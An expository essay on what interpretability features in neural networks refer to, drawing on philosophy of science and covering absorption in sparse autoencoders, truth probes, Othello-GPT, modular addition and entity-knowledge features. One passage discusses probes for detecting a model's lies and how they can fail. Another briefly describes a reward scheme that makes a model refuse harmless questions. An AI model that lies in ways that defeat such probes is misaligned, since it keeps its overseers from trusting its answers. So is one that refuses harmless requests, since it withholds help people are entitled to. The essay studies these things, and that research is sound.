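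The result under Psillos's conditions depends on which phenomena the label has to explain. False statements cause the activations, fit them and explain them, so all three conditions hold if the label only has to explain the activations. If it also has to explain the model's answers, tracking fails, because the feature has little to do with them. A researcher who chose the phenomena after seeing the results could therefore get either verdict. This is a version of Stanford's worry about hindsight, and it is why the first check includes the phenomena as well as the label.

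Rivat's range condition lets researchers report where a label is accurate instead of giving only a yes or no. Here, the label predicts the feature's activations well but predicts the model's answers badly, so its range includes only the activations. This is a sensible way to report the result, but researchers could narrow the range until almost any label passed. Even "deception" has a precision of 0.97 when the test includes only lies and sincere truths. A narrow range is informative only if the researchers also report where the label failed.

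On Hao's account, the claim that false statements activate the feature under the stated conditions is close enough to the results to be a candidate for fixing the reference. It isn't strictly true, because the feature makes 30 errors. To make it true, the researchers would have to find conditions that exclude those errors. The claim that the feature makes the model judge a statement false fails under the conditions of the experiment.

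The functional result should count most in judging what the model represents. A map carries information about the printer's ink without representing it, and this feature might carry information about false statements in the same way. But the researchers tested only two questions, so the model may use the feature for something they haven't tested. If swapping the feature's value changed how often the model corrected a speaker's mistakes, "someone says something false" would again be a good label. If it changed only how often the model wrote "however", the feature might instead be about contrast between sentences, which is common in passages that expose a false claim.

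## When a feature responds to the wrong things

The feature in the last example activated on 10 true claims and stayed inactive on 20 false ones. These counted as errors only because other tests had already supported the label "someone says something false". Often a researcher has no such tests and knows only that a feature labelled A also activates on some B, or stays inactive on some A.

There are several possible explanations when a feature that seems to represent A also responds to B. It may be about A and respond to B by mistake, like a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast. It may be about something broader than A or, if it misses some cases of A, something narrower. It may be about A on some occasions and B on others. Or it may be only part of the model's representation of A.

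### The disjunction problem

Fodor's disjunction problem arises when a feature that activates on A also activates on some B. The feature could represent A and activate on those B by mistake, or it could represent the broader category "A or those B" and make no mistakes. Both interpretations fit exactly the same activations. More examples don't help, because each new B that activates the feature can be counted as either another mistake or another member of the broader category.

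The information a feature carries also doesn't settle what it refers to. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined information so that a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a state can't have to carry this kind of information every time it represents something, because then it could never misrepresent. Looser definitions allow for error by requiring only that the state make a fire more likely. But when a smoke alarm goes off, both a fire and burnt toast are more likely, so these definitions don't determine which of the two the alarm is about.

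Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence, in which the mistaken response depends on the correct one but not vice versa. A horse in poor light produces an animal's "dog" state only because it looks like a dog and dogs produce that state. If dogs stopped producing it, horses would stop too. But if the animal learned to recognise horses in poor light, dogs would still produce the state.

To apply this to a model, a researcher would remove each response separately, by editing the weights or training the model further, and check whether the other remains. If the Llama feature responds to both "coffee" and "coffin" because of the letters "coff", stopping its response to those letters would remove both. Neither response would depend on the other, and the feature would be about the letters.

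One difficulty is that there are many ways to break a response, and they may have different side effects. Another is that a language model's response to coffee always depends on its response to some token, which might suggest that every feature is about tokens. Fodor answered a similar worry about people by saying that no single sight or sound is essential to thinking about dogs. That answer works for the Llama feature that responds to "espresso" and to discussion of coffee in Japanese, but not for a feature that needs the letters "coff".

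In a second solution, a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training selected it for responding to. A researcher would therefore measure which responses reduced the model's errors during training. One way is to retrain the model without any text about coffins. If the same feature forms and still activates on "coffin", that response is a by-product. But this test wouldn't settle whether the feature is about coffee or the letters "coff", since training on text about coffee could have favoured a response to either.

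The best-known objection to this solution is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman behaves like the original but has no history of selection, so under this solution its states would be about nothing. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts this for the moment of creation but thinks Swampman's states would acquire content as it learned from its successes and failures. By the same reasoning, a model whose weights were set by chance could acquire content only by learning afterward. Real models have a training history, so the objection matters more to the theory than to interpretability practice.

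The third solution is to ask which content explains the system's successes and failures. A researcher would switch the feature off on the mismatched cases and see whether the model does better or worse. This is the easiest of the three measurements, because a language model has an obvious measure of success, the probability it gives to the word that comes next. If the feature is about coffee and activates on "coffin" by mistake, switching it off in a passage about a funeral should help or make no difference. But suppressing it made Llama avoid "coffin", so the activation helps when "coffin" is the next word. By this standard, the feature is about the letters, and activating on "coffin" is not a mistake.

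An inaccurate representation can still lead to success. Baker and colleagues note that an animal may do best if it often mistakes harmless creatures for predators, because running away unnecessarily does it much less harm than being eaten. Similarly, if a developer penalises a model heavily for helping with a dangerous request and only lightly for refusing a harmless one, a "danger" feature may activate wrongly on a question about bleach and still help the model score well. The measurement therefore has to cover what the model does with the feature as well as whether the result is good.

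### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding's conditions for representing include information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Yetman thinks the last condition is there because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails, but argues that neither is enough on its own to explain this. A driver with an accurate map will reliably go astray if they line up its compass rose the wrong way round. A map of Toronto that is wrong about everything except the highways works perfectly for someone who uses only the highways. Yetman also offers knowledge as a counterexample to the condition, because knowledge represents the world even though nobody can know something false.

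The maps are good evidence that success also depends on how a system uses a representation. They are compatible with Harding's condition, which requires only that error be possible in principle. Both maps could show a street in the wrong place, and one of them does. Knowledge comes closer to a counterexample, but Harding could reply that the belief involved could have been false, and then it would not have been knowledge.

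The condition is also useful in practice, whatever its place in a general theory, because it requires researchers to specify which activations would be mistakes. If no activation could count against the label "coffee", a researcher who uses that label makes no claim about what the feature is about.

Baker and colleagues offer two ways to specify which responses are mistakes, using the example of a human brain area that responds to faces. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that such objects produce exactly the same activity in this area as real faces, although the study that supplied their pictures found differences. If we judge only by the information this activity carries, the area represents "a face or something that looks like one", so none of its responses are mistakes.

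The first way is to assume the area has a task. If that task is to help identify other people, responding to an outlet is a mistake, because an outlet isn't a person.

The second way is to assume a format that the rest of the system can read. Suppose faces and outlets produce different activity, but the next stage can only check whether the activity is above a cut-off. If faces produce a medium amount and outlets produce either very little or a great deal, no cut-off separates them. Even the best cut-off will class some outlets as faces. These are misrepresentations relative to the next stage, although the activity contains the information needed to avoid them.

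On this account, the same activation can be correct for one task and wrong for another. Llama's response to "coffin" helps it predict text, but would be a false alarm if a company used the same feature to flag conversations about drinks. The company chose that task, so the false alarm would be a fault in its monitor, not evidence that the model had confused coffins with coffee.

### Terms that refer only some of the time

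Whether we explain a feature's unexpected activations as errors or as signs of a broader concept, we assume that the feature is about the same thing every time it activates. It seems doubtful that Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to the same thing every time he used it. If it always referred to oxygen, it is hard to see what was wrong with his theory of it, but if it never did, then his reports of how long a mouse lived in the gas didn't refer to any real substance.

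Kitcher judges each use of a term separately. When Priestley reported what happened to the mouse, he meant to talk about the gas he had collected, so "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen. The term referred to nothing when he used it to mean whatever remains after air loses its phlogiston. A term can get its reference in several ways, and the speaker's main intention on each occasion determines which one applies.

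The philosopher of science McLeish objects that nothing settles which uses are which, and considers three things that might:

- Modern readers could decide, by asking what they would have meant in Priestley's place. But then whether Priestley referred to oxygen would depend on what is in our minds rather than his.
- Facts about the world could decide, such as which gas was in the vessel. But these run into the qua problem, since the vessel contained oxygen, a gas, and something that keeps mice alive.
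- What Priestley would have said if someone had told him the truth about phlogiston could decide. But there may be no fact about what he would have said, and McLeish sees no reason why it should determine what he actually referred to.

McLeish also thinks our intuitions about the difficult cases are unstable, so any verdict would be arbitrary. McLeish instead proposes that such terms partly referred and partly failed to refer.

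This extends an idea that Hartry Field proposed in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton assumed that an object's mass is the same however fast it moves, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity does both. Proper mass, m, doesn't depend on speed. Relativistic mass, which gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, is

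M = m/√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. Field argued, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, that Newtonians' "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both. A claim is then true if it holds for both quantities and false if it holds for neither. "Mass doesn't change with speed" holds for proper mass only, so it is neither true nor false.

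Newtonians had no reason to notice that relativistic mass differs from rest mass. The earth moves round the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, and at that speed the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, compared with 25% at 60% of the speed of light.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientists' definitions are generally imprecise, but that this usually does no harm because the imprecision doesn't affect what the term refers to. Scientists need to refine a term only in the special cases where it does. Norton (2011), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that a term can keep its referent despite a great deal of error if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to.

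There are often several similar interpretations of a feature. In ordinary text, "about coffee" and "contains the letters coff" apply to nearly the same passages, just as the two masses are nearly equal at low speeds. A feature that the model uses for both purposes might therefore partially refer to each, and we couldn't tell this from most text.

McLeish's objection is less serious for features than for Priestley. A researcher can rerun a model on the same sentence, change one thing and see what later layers do with the feature. So there are facts about how the model used the feature on that occasion and what would have happened if something had been different. If later layers used it to choose the topic in one sentence and the spelling in another, we would have a principled reason to treat the two activations differently. We would still need to explain why use should determine reference,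 but that question applies to the functional criterion generally.

### Words that another feature has taken over

A mismatch can also come from the method that found the feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how dictionary entries represent the first letters of words, which are never in doubt. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activations on that word. They trained a probe for each letter, then looked for the dictionary entry closest to each probe.

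No dictionary's entries identified words' first letters as well as the probes did. In one dictionary, entry 6510 activated on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it didn't activate on "short", although the model could spell that word. Entry 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

Entry 1085, the entry for "short", had absorbed some of the missing information about starting with S. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of entry 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as entry 6510 did on other words, so it added about as much of the S direction to the model's state. Switching it off affected the model's preference for S over the other letters by far more than switching off any other entry. After the researchers removed the part of entry 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, switching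 off the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with four features, each with its own direction. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four entries found all of them perfectly. Then they changed one feature so that it occurred only with another, as the specific feature "short" occurs only with the general feature "starts with S". After this change, the entry for the general feature stayed inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

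The training penalty explains why. Let a₀ be the direction for "starts with S" and a₁ the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The word "short" has both, so its activation is a₀ + a₁. A dictionary with separate entries for the two properties gives each a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one entry for the combined direction, scaled to length 1, needs only

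a₀ + a₁ = √2 × (a₀ + a₁)/√2

which is a total strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so any penalty on strength favours the combined entry. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction part of the training objective is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The penalty that causes absorption is the researchers' addition.

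Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. They probably underestimated it, because they counted a case only if the main entry was completely inactive and one other entry had a much larger effect than the rest. A later benchmark, SAEBench, measures the share of a concept's cases that the main entry misses and other entries cover. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a 30% score when other entries take over three out of ten words starting with S.

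The model uses the S direction to produce the first letter of "short". This behaviour doesn't fit the claim that entry 6510 misrepresents "short" as not starting with S, or the claim that it accurately represents a strange concept, "starts with S but isn't 'short'". Both claims treat entry 6510 as the whole of the model's representation of S, when it is only part of it. "Starts with S" is a fair label for the direction that the probe found, but it describes the entry poorly. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that, because of absorption, an inactive entry doesn't show that the information is absent.

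Researchers have since tried to remove the incentive for absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has no room for an entry for "short", so its reconstruction would lack the S direction if its entry for S stayed inactive on that word. Other designs link specific entries to general ones. These changes address the cause, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which builds on the nested design, still lists absorption among the limitations of current dictionaries.

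The same pressure can produce the opposite mismatch. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a general feature that replaces its specific ones, so that "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single entry for fruit. They calculate when this is the cheapest solution. Suppose that k fruits are present, and that each has the shared fruit direction plus a distinctive part of length α, with all these parts at right angles. Suppose also that each active entry costs λ. Separate entries for the fruits reconstruct everything and cost kλ. A single fruit entry costs λ but leaves out the k distinctive parts, which adds a squared error of kα². The single entry is cheaper if

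λ + kα² < kλ

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two fruits and α = 0.5, this happens when λ is above 0.5. In artificial data, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. An entry labelled "apple" because most of its examples were about apples would then also activate on pears. It would be about something broader than its label, but that breadth would come from the sparsity penalty rather than from the model.

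### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. A classifier that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" but not "Paris is not in France" seems to be a poor detector of truth.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failure with two directions. One, g, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other, q, separates them in affirmative statements but has the opposite effect in negated ones. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

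tg + tnq

For affirmative statements n is 1, so this is t(g + q), and a probe trained only on them will find something close to g + q. For negated statements it is t(g − q). The probe's score on those is

t(g + q)·(g − q) = t(|g|² − |q|²)

If g is longer than q, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance. If q is longer, the probe gets every negated statement backwards.

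How well a probe separates true statements from false ones can depend on which layer of the model it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured how often each probe scored a true statement above a false one, where 1 means always, 0.5 is chance and 0 means never. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, they scored close to 0 in layers 4–10 but did well in the middle layers.

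The lengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, g accounted for more than q. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

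A probe that was simply bad at negation would be right about half the time and score about 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe is almost always wrong, so it is tracking something accurately, and the values of tn show what that could be.

| Statement | t (true or false) | tn |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 |

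The last column is 1 whenever the city is in the country. The early probe gets negated statements wrong if it is about truth, but gets all four statements right if it is about whether the city is in the country, so the second description is much better. A shallower description would also fit, such as whether the two names often appear together in text, and Poulis and colleagues suspect that early probes capture surface features. A city like Tijuana could help to separate these two possibilities, because it is in Mexico but writers often mention it along with the United States.

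Comparisons of numbers show the same kind of reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that use only the wording of each statement. When the researchers trained a wording classifier on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one is smaller, its accuracy was 0. The probe for a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.07, and the one for a model with 70 billion scored 0.55. A truth detector should score far higher than all three, and the two lowest scores are what one would expect from a classifier that responds to signs that the first number is larger.

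Training on both kinds of comparison removes that shortcut, because a bigger first number makes half the statements true and half false. Probes trained this way scored 0.97 for both models on a different subject, whether a Spanish word has a given English translation, while the wording classifier scored 0.49. This is strong evidence that the models represent something close to truth, at least for simple statements of fact.

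The evidence is weaker for statements that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalise much less well when the model has to count cities or do arithmetic, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changes the direction a probe finds and can make probes for simple facts generalise better.

Truth can also coincide with what the model is supposed to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on examples where the prescribed answer is true can't distinguish the two. If the prescribed answer is always false in a later test, a probe that is right about the truth in 10% of cases matches the prescribed answer in the other 90%. Another probe may still be able to read the truth from the same activations, so this failure doesn't mean that the model no longer represents the truth. The problem matters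 for detecting lies, because a model's answer differs from the truth when it lies.

As of 2026, "truth" is a reasonable label for some directions in the middle layers of some models when they are applied to short factual statements and the training examples rule out the obvious alternatives. It is a bad label for a direction from an early layer, even one that classifies affirmative statements accurately.

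### Telling the diagnoses apart

Each diagnosis predicts different results for further experiments.

| Diagnosis | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Error | Making it clear that a case is B stops the activation. Switching the feature off on such cases usually improves the model's predictions. |
| Broader concept | The activation persists however clear the case is, and new members of the broader category also activate the feature. Switching it off does similar damage on A and B. |
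| Narrower concept | The missed cases share some property that also predicts new misses, and the model doesn't treat them like other A in what it does with the feature. |
| Mixed reference | Changing the feature affects one thing on some inputs and something else on others, and no single description covers both. |
| Fragment | The model still treats the missed cases as A. Other features supply the missing part, and removing it from them changes the model's behaviour. |

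No single result is decisive. Switching a feature off can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to its label, so researchers should compare the effect with that of switching off other features of similar strength. A feature that is about something subtler than A or B might also stop activating when the context is clearer. And a complicated enough description can always turn mixed reference into one broad concept, so the description should also predict cases not used to write it.

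The funeral sentence suggests that the coffee feature is about spelling there, which completes half of one of these experiments. The other half would be to suppress the feature in a passage about a café. If the model then avoided the word "coffee" but still wrote about espresso, the feature would be about spelling there too. If the model stopped writing about the drink altogether, the feature would be about coffee in the café passage and about spelling in the funeral sentence, much as "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen only some of the time.

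## When a model divides the world differently but accurately

A feature may also match no human word because the model sorts things correctly but differently from us. A researcher can easily mistake this for an error, because comparing the feature with a human concept turns up exceptions in both cases. Phlogiston theory may be a historical example.

### What survives of phlogiston theory

Phlogiston theory divided many chemical changes into two opposite types, dephlogistication (such as a metal turning into calx) and phlogistication (such as the calx turning back into metal). In 2009 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz matched these with the modern categories of oxidation (losing electrons) and reduction (gaining electrons), but he did not claim a counterpart for "phlogiston" itself.

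The experiments with inflammable air show how far the match goes. When zinc dissolves in acid, it gives electrons to hydrogen ions, which form hydrogen gas:

Zn → Zn²⁺ + 2e⁻

2H⁺ + 2e⁻ → H₂

When that gas turns lead calx into lead, the hydrogen passes electrons on to the lead, and what is left of it joins the calx's oxygen to form water:

H₂ → 2H⁺ + 2e⁻

Pb²⁺ + 2e⁻ → Pb

Phlogiston chemists thought that phlogiston left the first metal, came off as inflammable air and entered the calx. Electrons take the same route.

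Schurz also gave a general reason to expect such matches. Suppose a theory uses a property φ to connect different tests. In circumstances A₁, a thing has φ exactly when it shows result R₁, and in circumstances A₂, exactly when it shows R₂. The theory then predicts that whatever shows R₁ in the first test will show R₂ in the second, even if the two tests have nothing obvious in common. Suppose these predictions are correct, and a later theory explains them using properties of its own. Schurz proved that, under certain conditions, the later theory must contain some description φ* such that

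in any of the circumstances A₁, A₂, …, a thing has φ if and only if it has φ*

The match covers only those circumstances, and φ and φ* can still differ in meaning.

In 2011, James Ladyman used the case of phlogiston to defend structural realism, the view that successful theories describe the relations between things correctly even when they are wrong about the things themselves. Phlogiston theorists were right that burning, calcination and breathing are processes of one type, and that smelting is the reverse. Those relations are real whether or not "phlogiston" referred to anything. John Worrall had revived structural realism in 1989, using the example of Fresnel's equations for reflected light, which physicists kept after abandoning the ether.

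Chang goes further and argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. They had explained why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals are rich in phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory left this resemblance unexplained. Modern physics explains that metals shine and conduct electricity because some of their electrons move freely. Chang suggests that chemists who kept phlogiston might have reached ideas about chemical energy and electrons earlier. Nobody can check that, but the case of metals shows that a better theory can leave out a correct grouping that the worse one included.

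The obvious objection is that Stahl had never heard of electrons, so he could not have meant them by "phlogiston". A modern reader who translates "phlogiston" as "electrons" also chooses which parts of the theory to translate. For example, chemists called the air left after a fire "phlogisticated air", but that air is mostly nitrogen, which has not taken up electrons from the fire, so the translation fails there.

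Structural realists can accept that Stahl meant something else, because they claim only that the relations in his theory match real ones. Hindsight is the more serious problem, because a translator with enough freedom to choose could probably find something true in any theory.

### What makes a translation more than a coincidence

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's early version of structural realism. If we say only that things in the world stand in some relations that have a certain pattern, our claim is true of any collection with enough members, because we can always define relations that produce the pattern. The theorem that every network implements every algorithm if any map is allowed holds for much the same reason.

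A useful test of structural correspondence therefore has to restrict the translation. The translation should preserve the relations between terms and the predictions people make with them, including predictions about the effects of interventions. Researchers should settle on the translation before the test, and it should work on cases they did not use to find it.

Chlorine is a good new case for the phlogiston translation, because someone could work out the translation from metals and calxes alone. Carl Wilhelm Scheele made chlorine in 1774 from what we now call hydrochloric acid, and he considered it to be that acid without its phlogiston. If losing phlogiston is losing electrons, he was right:

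2Cl⁻ → Cl₂ + 2e⁻

Lavoisier's followers wrongly thought chlorine contained oxygen. The translation works for chlorine but not for nitrogen, so, like any other theory, it is accurate only within a certain range.

For a network, causal abstraction makes the idea of a translation exact. Geiger and colleagues call it a recarving when someone describes the same system with a different set of variables. The function τ from the old variables to the new ones must be reversible, so that no information is lost. In their example, the usual algorithm for the picture-matching task computes B₁ (does the first pair match?) and B₂ (does the second?) and answers yes if they are equal. Another circuit computes

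D₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise

D₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise

and gives D₂ as its answer. The translation is

B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

This is reversible and gives the right values for every input. But the second circuit computes D₂ directly from the four pictures, and nothing in it uses D₁. Changing D₁ therefore does not affect the answer, while changing B₁ in the usual algorithm reverses it. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, a researcher has to set D₁ to 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

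Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the algorithm under this translation, but they doubt that we should explain its success by saying it compares each pair. This seems right, because for a translation to show that two schemes describe the same thing, a simple change in one should be a fairly simple change in the other.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, looked for structural realism in five influential papers on machine learning and found it in none. Three of them treated a network's representations as constructs that depend on its design and data. One person classified all five papers, so this is weak evidence about the field. Structural realism and the constructive view can also both be true of a particular feature, because a network's design can influence which true description of the world the network learns.

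### Mine and yours

A network trained on Othello moves is the clearest known case of a model that divides the world differently from us. In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour.

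In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was lists of squares, such as A4 and H6, without the rules or a board. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was 0.02%, so it can't have just memorised games.

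They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with an extra non-linear step misclassified as few as 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the non-linear probes misclassified about a quarter of squares, so their accuracy on Othello-GPT depended on what the model had learned. Othello-GPT seemed to represent the same board as we do but store it in a complicated form.

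Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. They trained linear probes to read whether each disc was "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%. A probe would score roughly 75% if it identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc, since a little under half the squares are empty on average.

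The translation between the two schemes is easy to write down. For a given square, let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Let p be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Then the "mine or yours" value is

m = c × p

and because p × p is always 1,

c = m × p

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can therefore convert either description into the other. A linear probe can't make this conversion because it can add m and p but not multiply them. The network can therefore contain all the information needed to identify black without having a direction for it.

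The network's scheme also suits its task better than ours does. The rules for legal moves stay the same if the two colours are swapped, so a player only needs to know which discs are their own. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that people picture the board as black and white discs, but the network has to play each side in turn.

If a researcher tested the "mine" direction for one square only on black's turns, the label "black disc" would fit almost perfectly. On white's turns the label would be wrong almost every time, as some truth probes were on sentences containing "not", and in both cases the error is in the label.

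Othello-GPT passes most of the test for structural correspondence. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the rules of Othello determine which board follows from any list of moves, so the translation is fixed in advance. To test interventions, Nanda and colleagues changed one disc in each of 1,000 positions from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, by adding the probe's direction to the activations. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02.

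Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that copy information from earlier moves, also attend only to one player's moves, as one would expect if the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that linear probes work even on a single-layer version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

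Late in the game, however, the network probably uses both its board and some other method to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its board and then uses the board to find legal moves. Consistent with this, editing the board still changes the network's moves correctly late in the game. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the network often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board is correct. They suggest that it may use shortcuts when few empty squares remain.

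The network also has directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped. A person could name these easily, but someone looking only for black and white discs would have missed them.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 is 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead treated each number as an angle and added by rotating.

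Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a point on a circle. It can then combine two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

There is a similar formula for the sine. Each possible answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, which is almost as good. With k = 40, they score −0.61, but some other wrong answers score highly. The network used five values of k and added the scores, so only the right answer did well on all of them.

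No part of this method corresponds to subtracting 113. The features still represent exact facts about numbers, but a researcher who looked only at what activates them could easily mistake them for noise. With k = 2, for example, the cosine is high for numbers near 0, 56 and 112, which seem to have nothing in common. The pattern makes sense only together with the sine and the rule for adding angles. No single feature here has a useful human label, so the translation has to match a set of features to an entire operation.

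The usual tools might not find such a scheme. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features lie along directions and are usually inactive. The cosine above is never zero for the 113 numbers, so an autoencoder might divide the circle among many entries, each for a few neighbouring points, and hide the rotation. This matters for larger models too, because in 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models such as GPT-J also represent numbers partly as positions on circles and use them for ordinary addition.

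### Names the model knows

A large language model's features can also sort things by their relation to the model itself. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

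They then looked for dictionary entries that are active on one group and not the other. An entry's score for a type of name was

share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

or the reverse for entries that detect unknown names. To find general entries, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four types. The best entry for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The best one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The most general entries were in the middle layers.

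Increasing the entry for unknown names made the smaller model's chat version refuse to answer almost every question about unknown names. It also made the model refuse to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Increasing the entry for known names made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

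"A name this model can recall facts about" fits the first entry better than "famous" or "real". Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Although the songs are real, the entries for unknown names were active more often on them, and the entries for known names less often. Which names the label covers depends on the model, just as who counts as "my friends" depends on the speaker, so two models can classify the same song differently and both be right.

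The evidence doesn't rule out that the entry responds to names that were common in the training text, because models can usually recall the most facts about those names. Ferrando and colleagues also admit that a model could guess some facts about a name without having learned them. A better test would train a model on a few facts about an obscure player, then on the same number of sentences that mention another player but give no facts. If the entry responds to learned facts rather than to how often a name appears, only the first player's name should activate it.

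### Chess concepts that people had to learn

People can understand "mine", rotation and "a name I know" without much help. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human, may use concepts that no human player has. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in its activations. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

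They then showed four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the concepts. The players first chose their own moves, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions, on which all four did better. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) note that all four players had won a world championship title, and conclude that the concepts were "alien, but learnable".

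This is probably the best evidence so far that people can acquire a concept from a model. But four players is a small group, and it is hard to tell whether they learned a concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style. Choosing a good move is also only indirect evidence that a player has the same concept as the program. In a stricter test, the players would sort new positions by whether the concept applies, including some where it applies but a different concept would lead to the same move.

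The researchers discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, so we can't infer from the study's success how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and models have different concepts, even where they seem to share one. Their example is a neuron that an OpenAI team labelled "sentiment" because it tracked whether reviews were positive or negative. They would add a small M, for "machine", to the label to remind researchers that the model's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has discovered. More generally, they argue that we need new words to understand AI.

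Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that a longer description in existing words could replace a new word, but they argue that long descriptions are too cumbersome to think and talk with. It would be hard to discuss courthouses if we had to define "house" each time. They therefore argue mainly that new words are useful, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests. A label such as "entry 30,028" can also refer to something before anyone understands it, just as a new word can.

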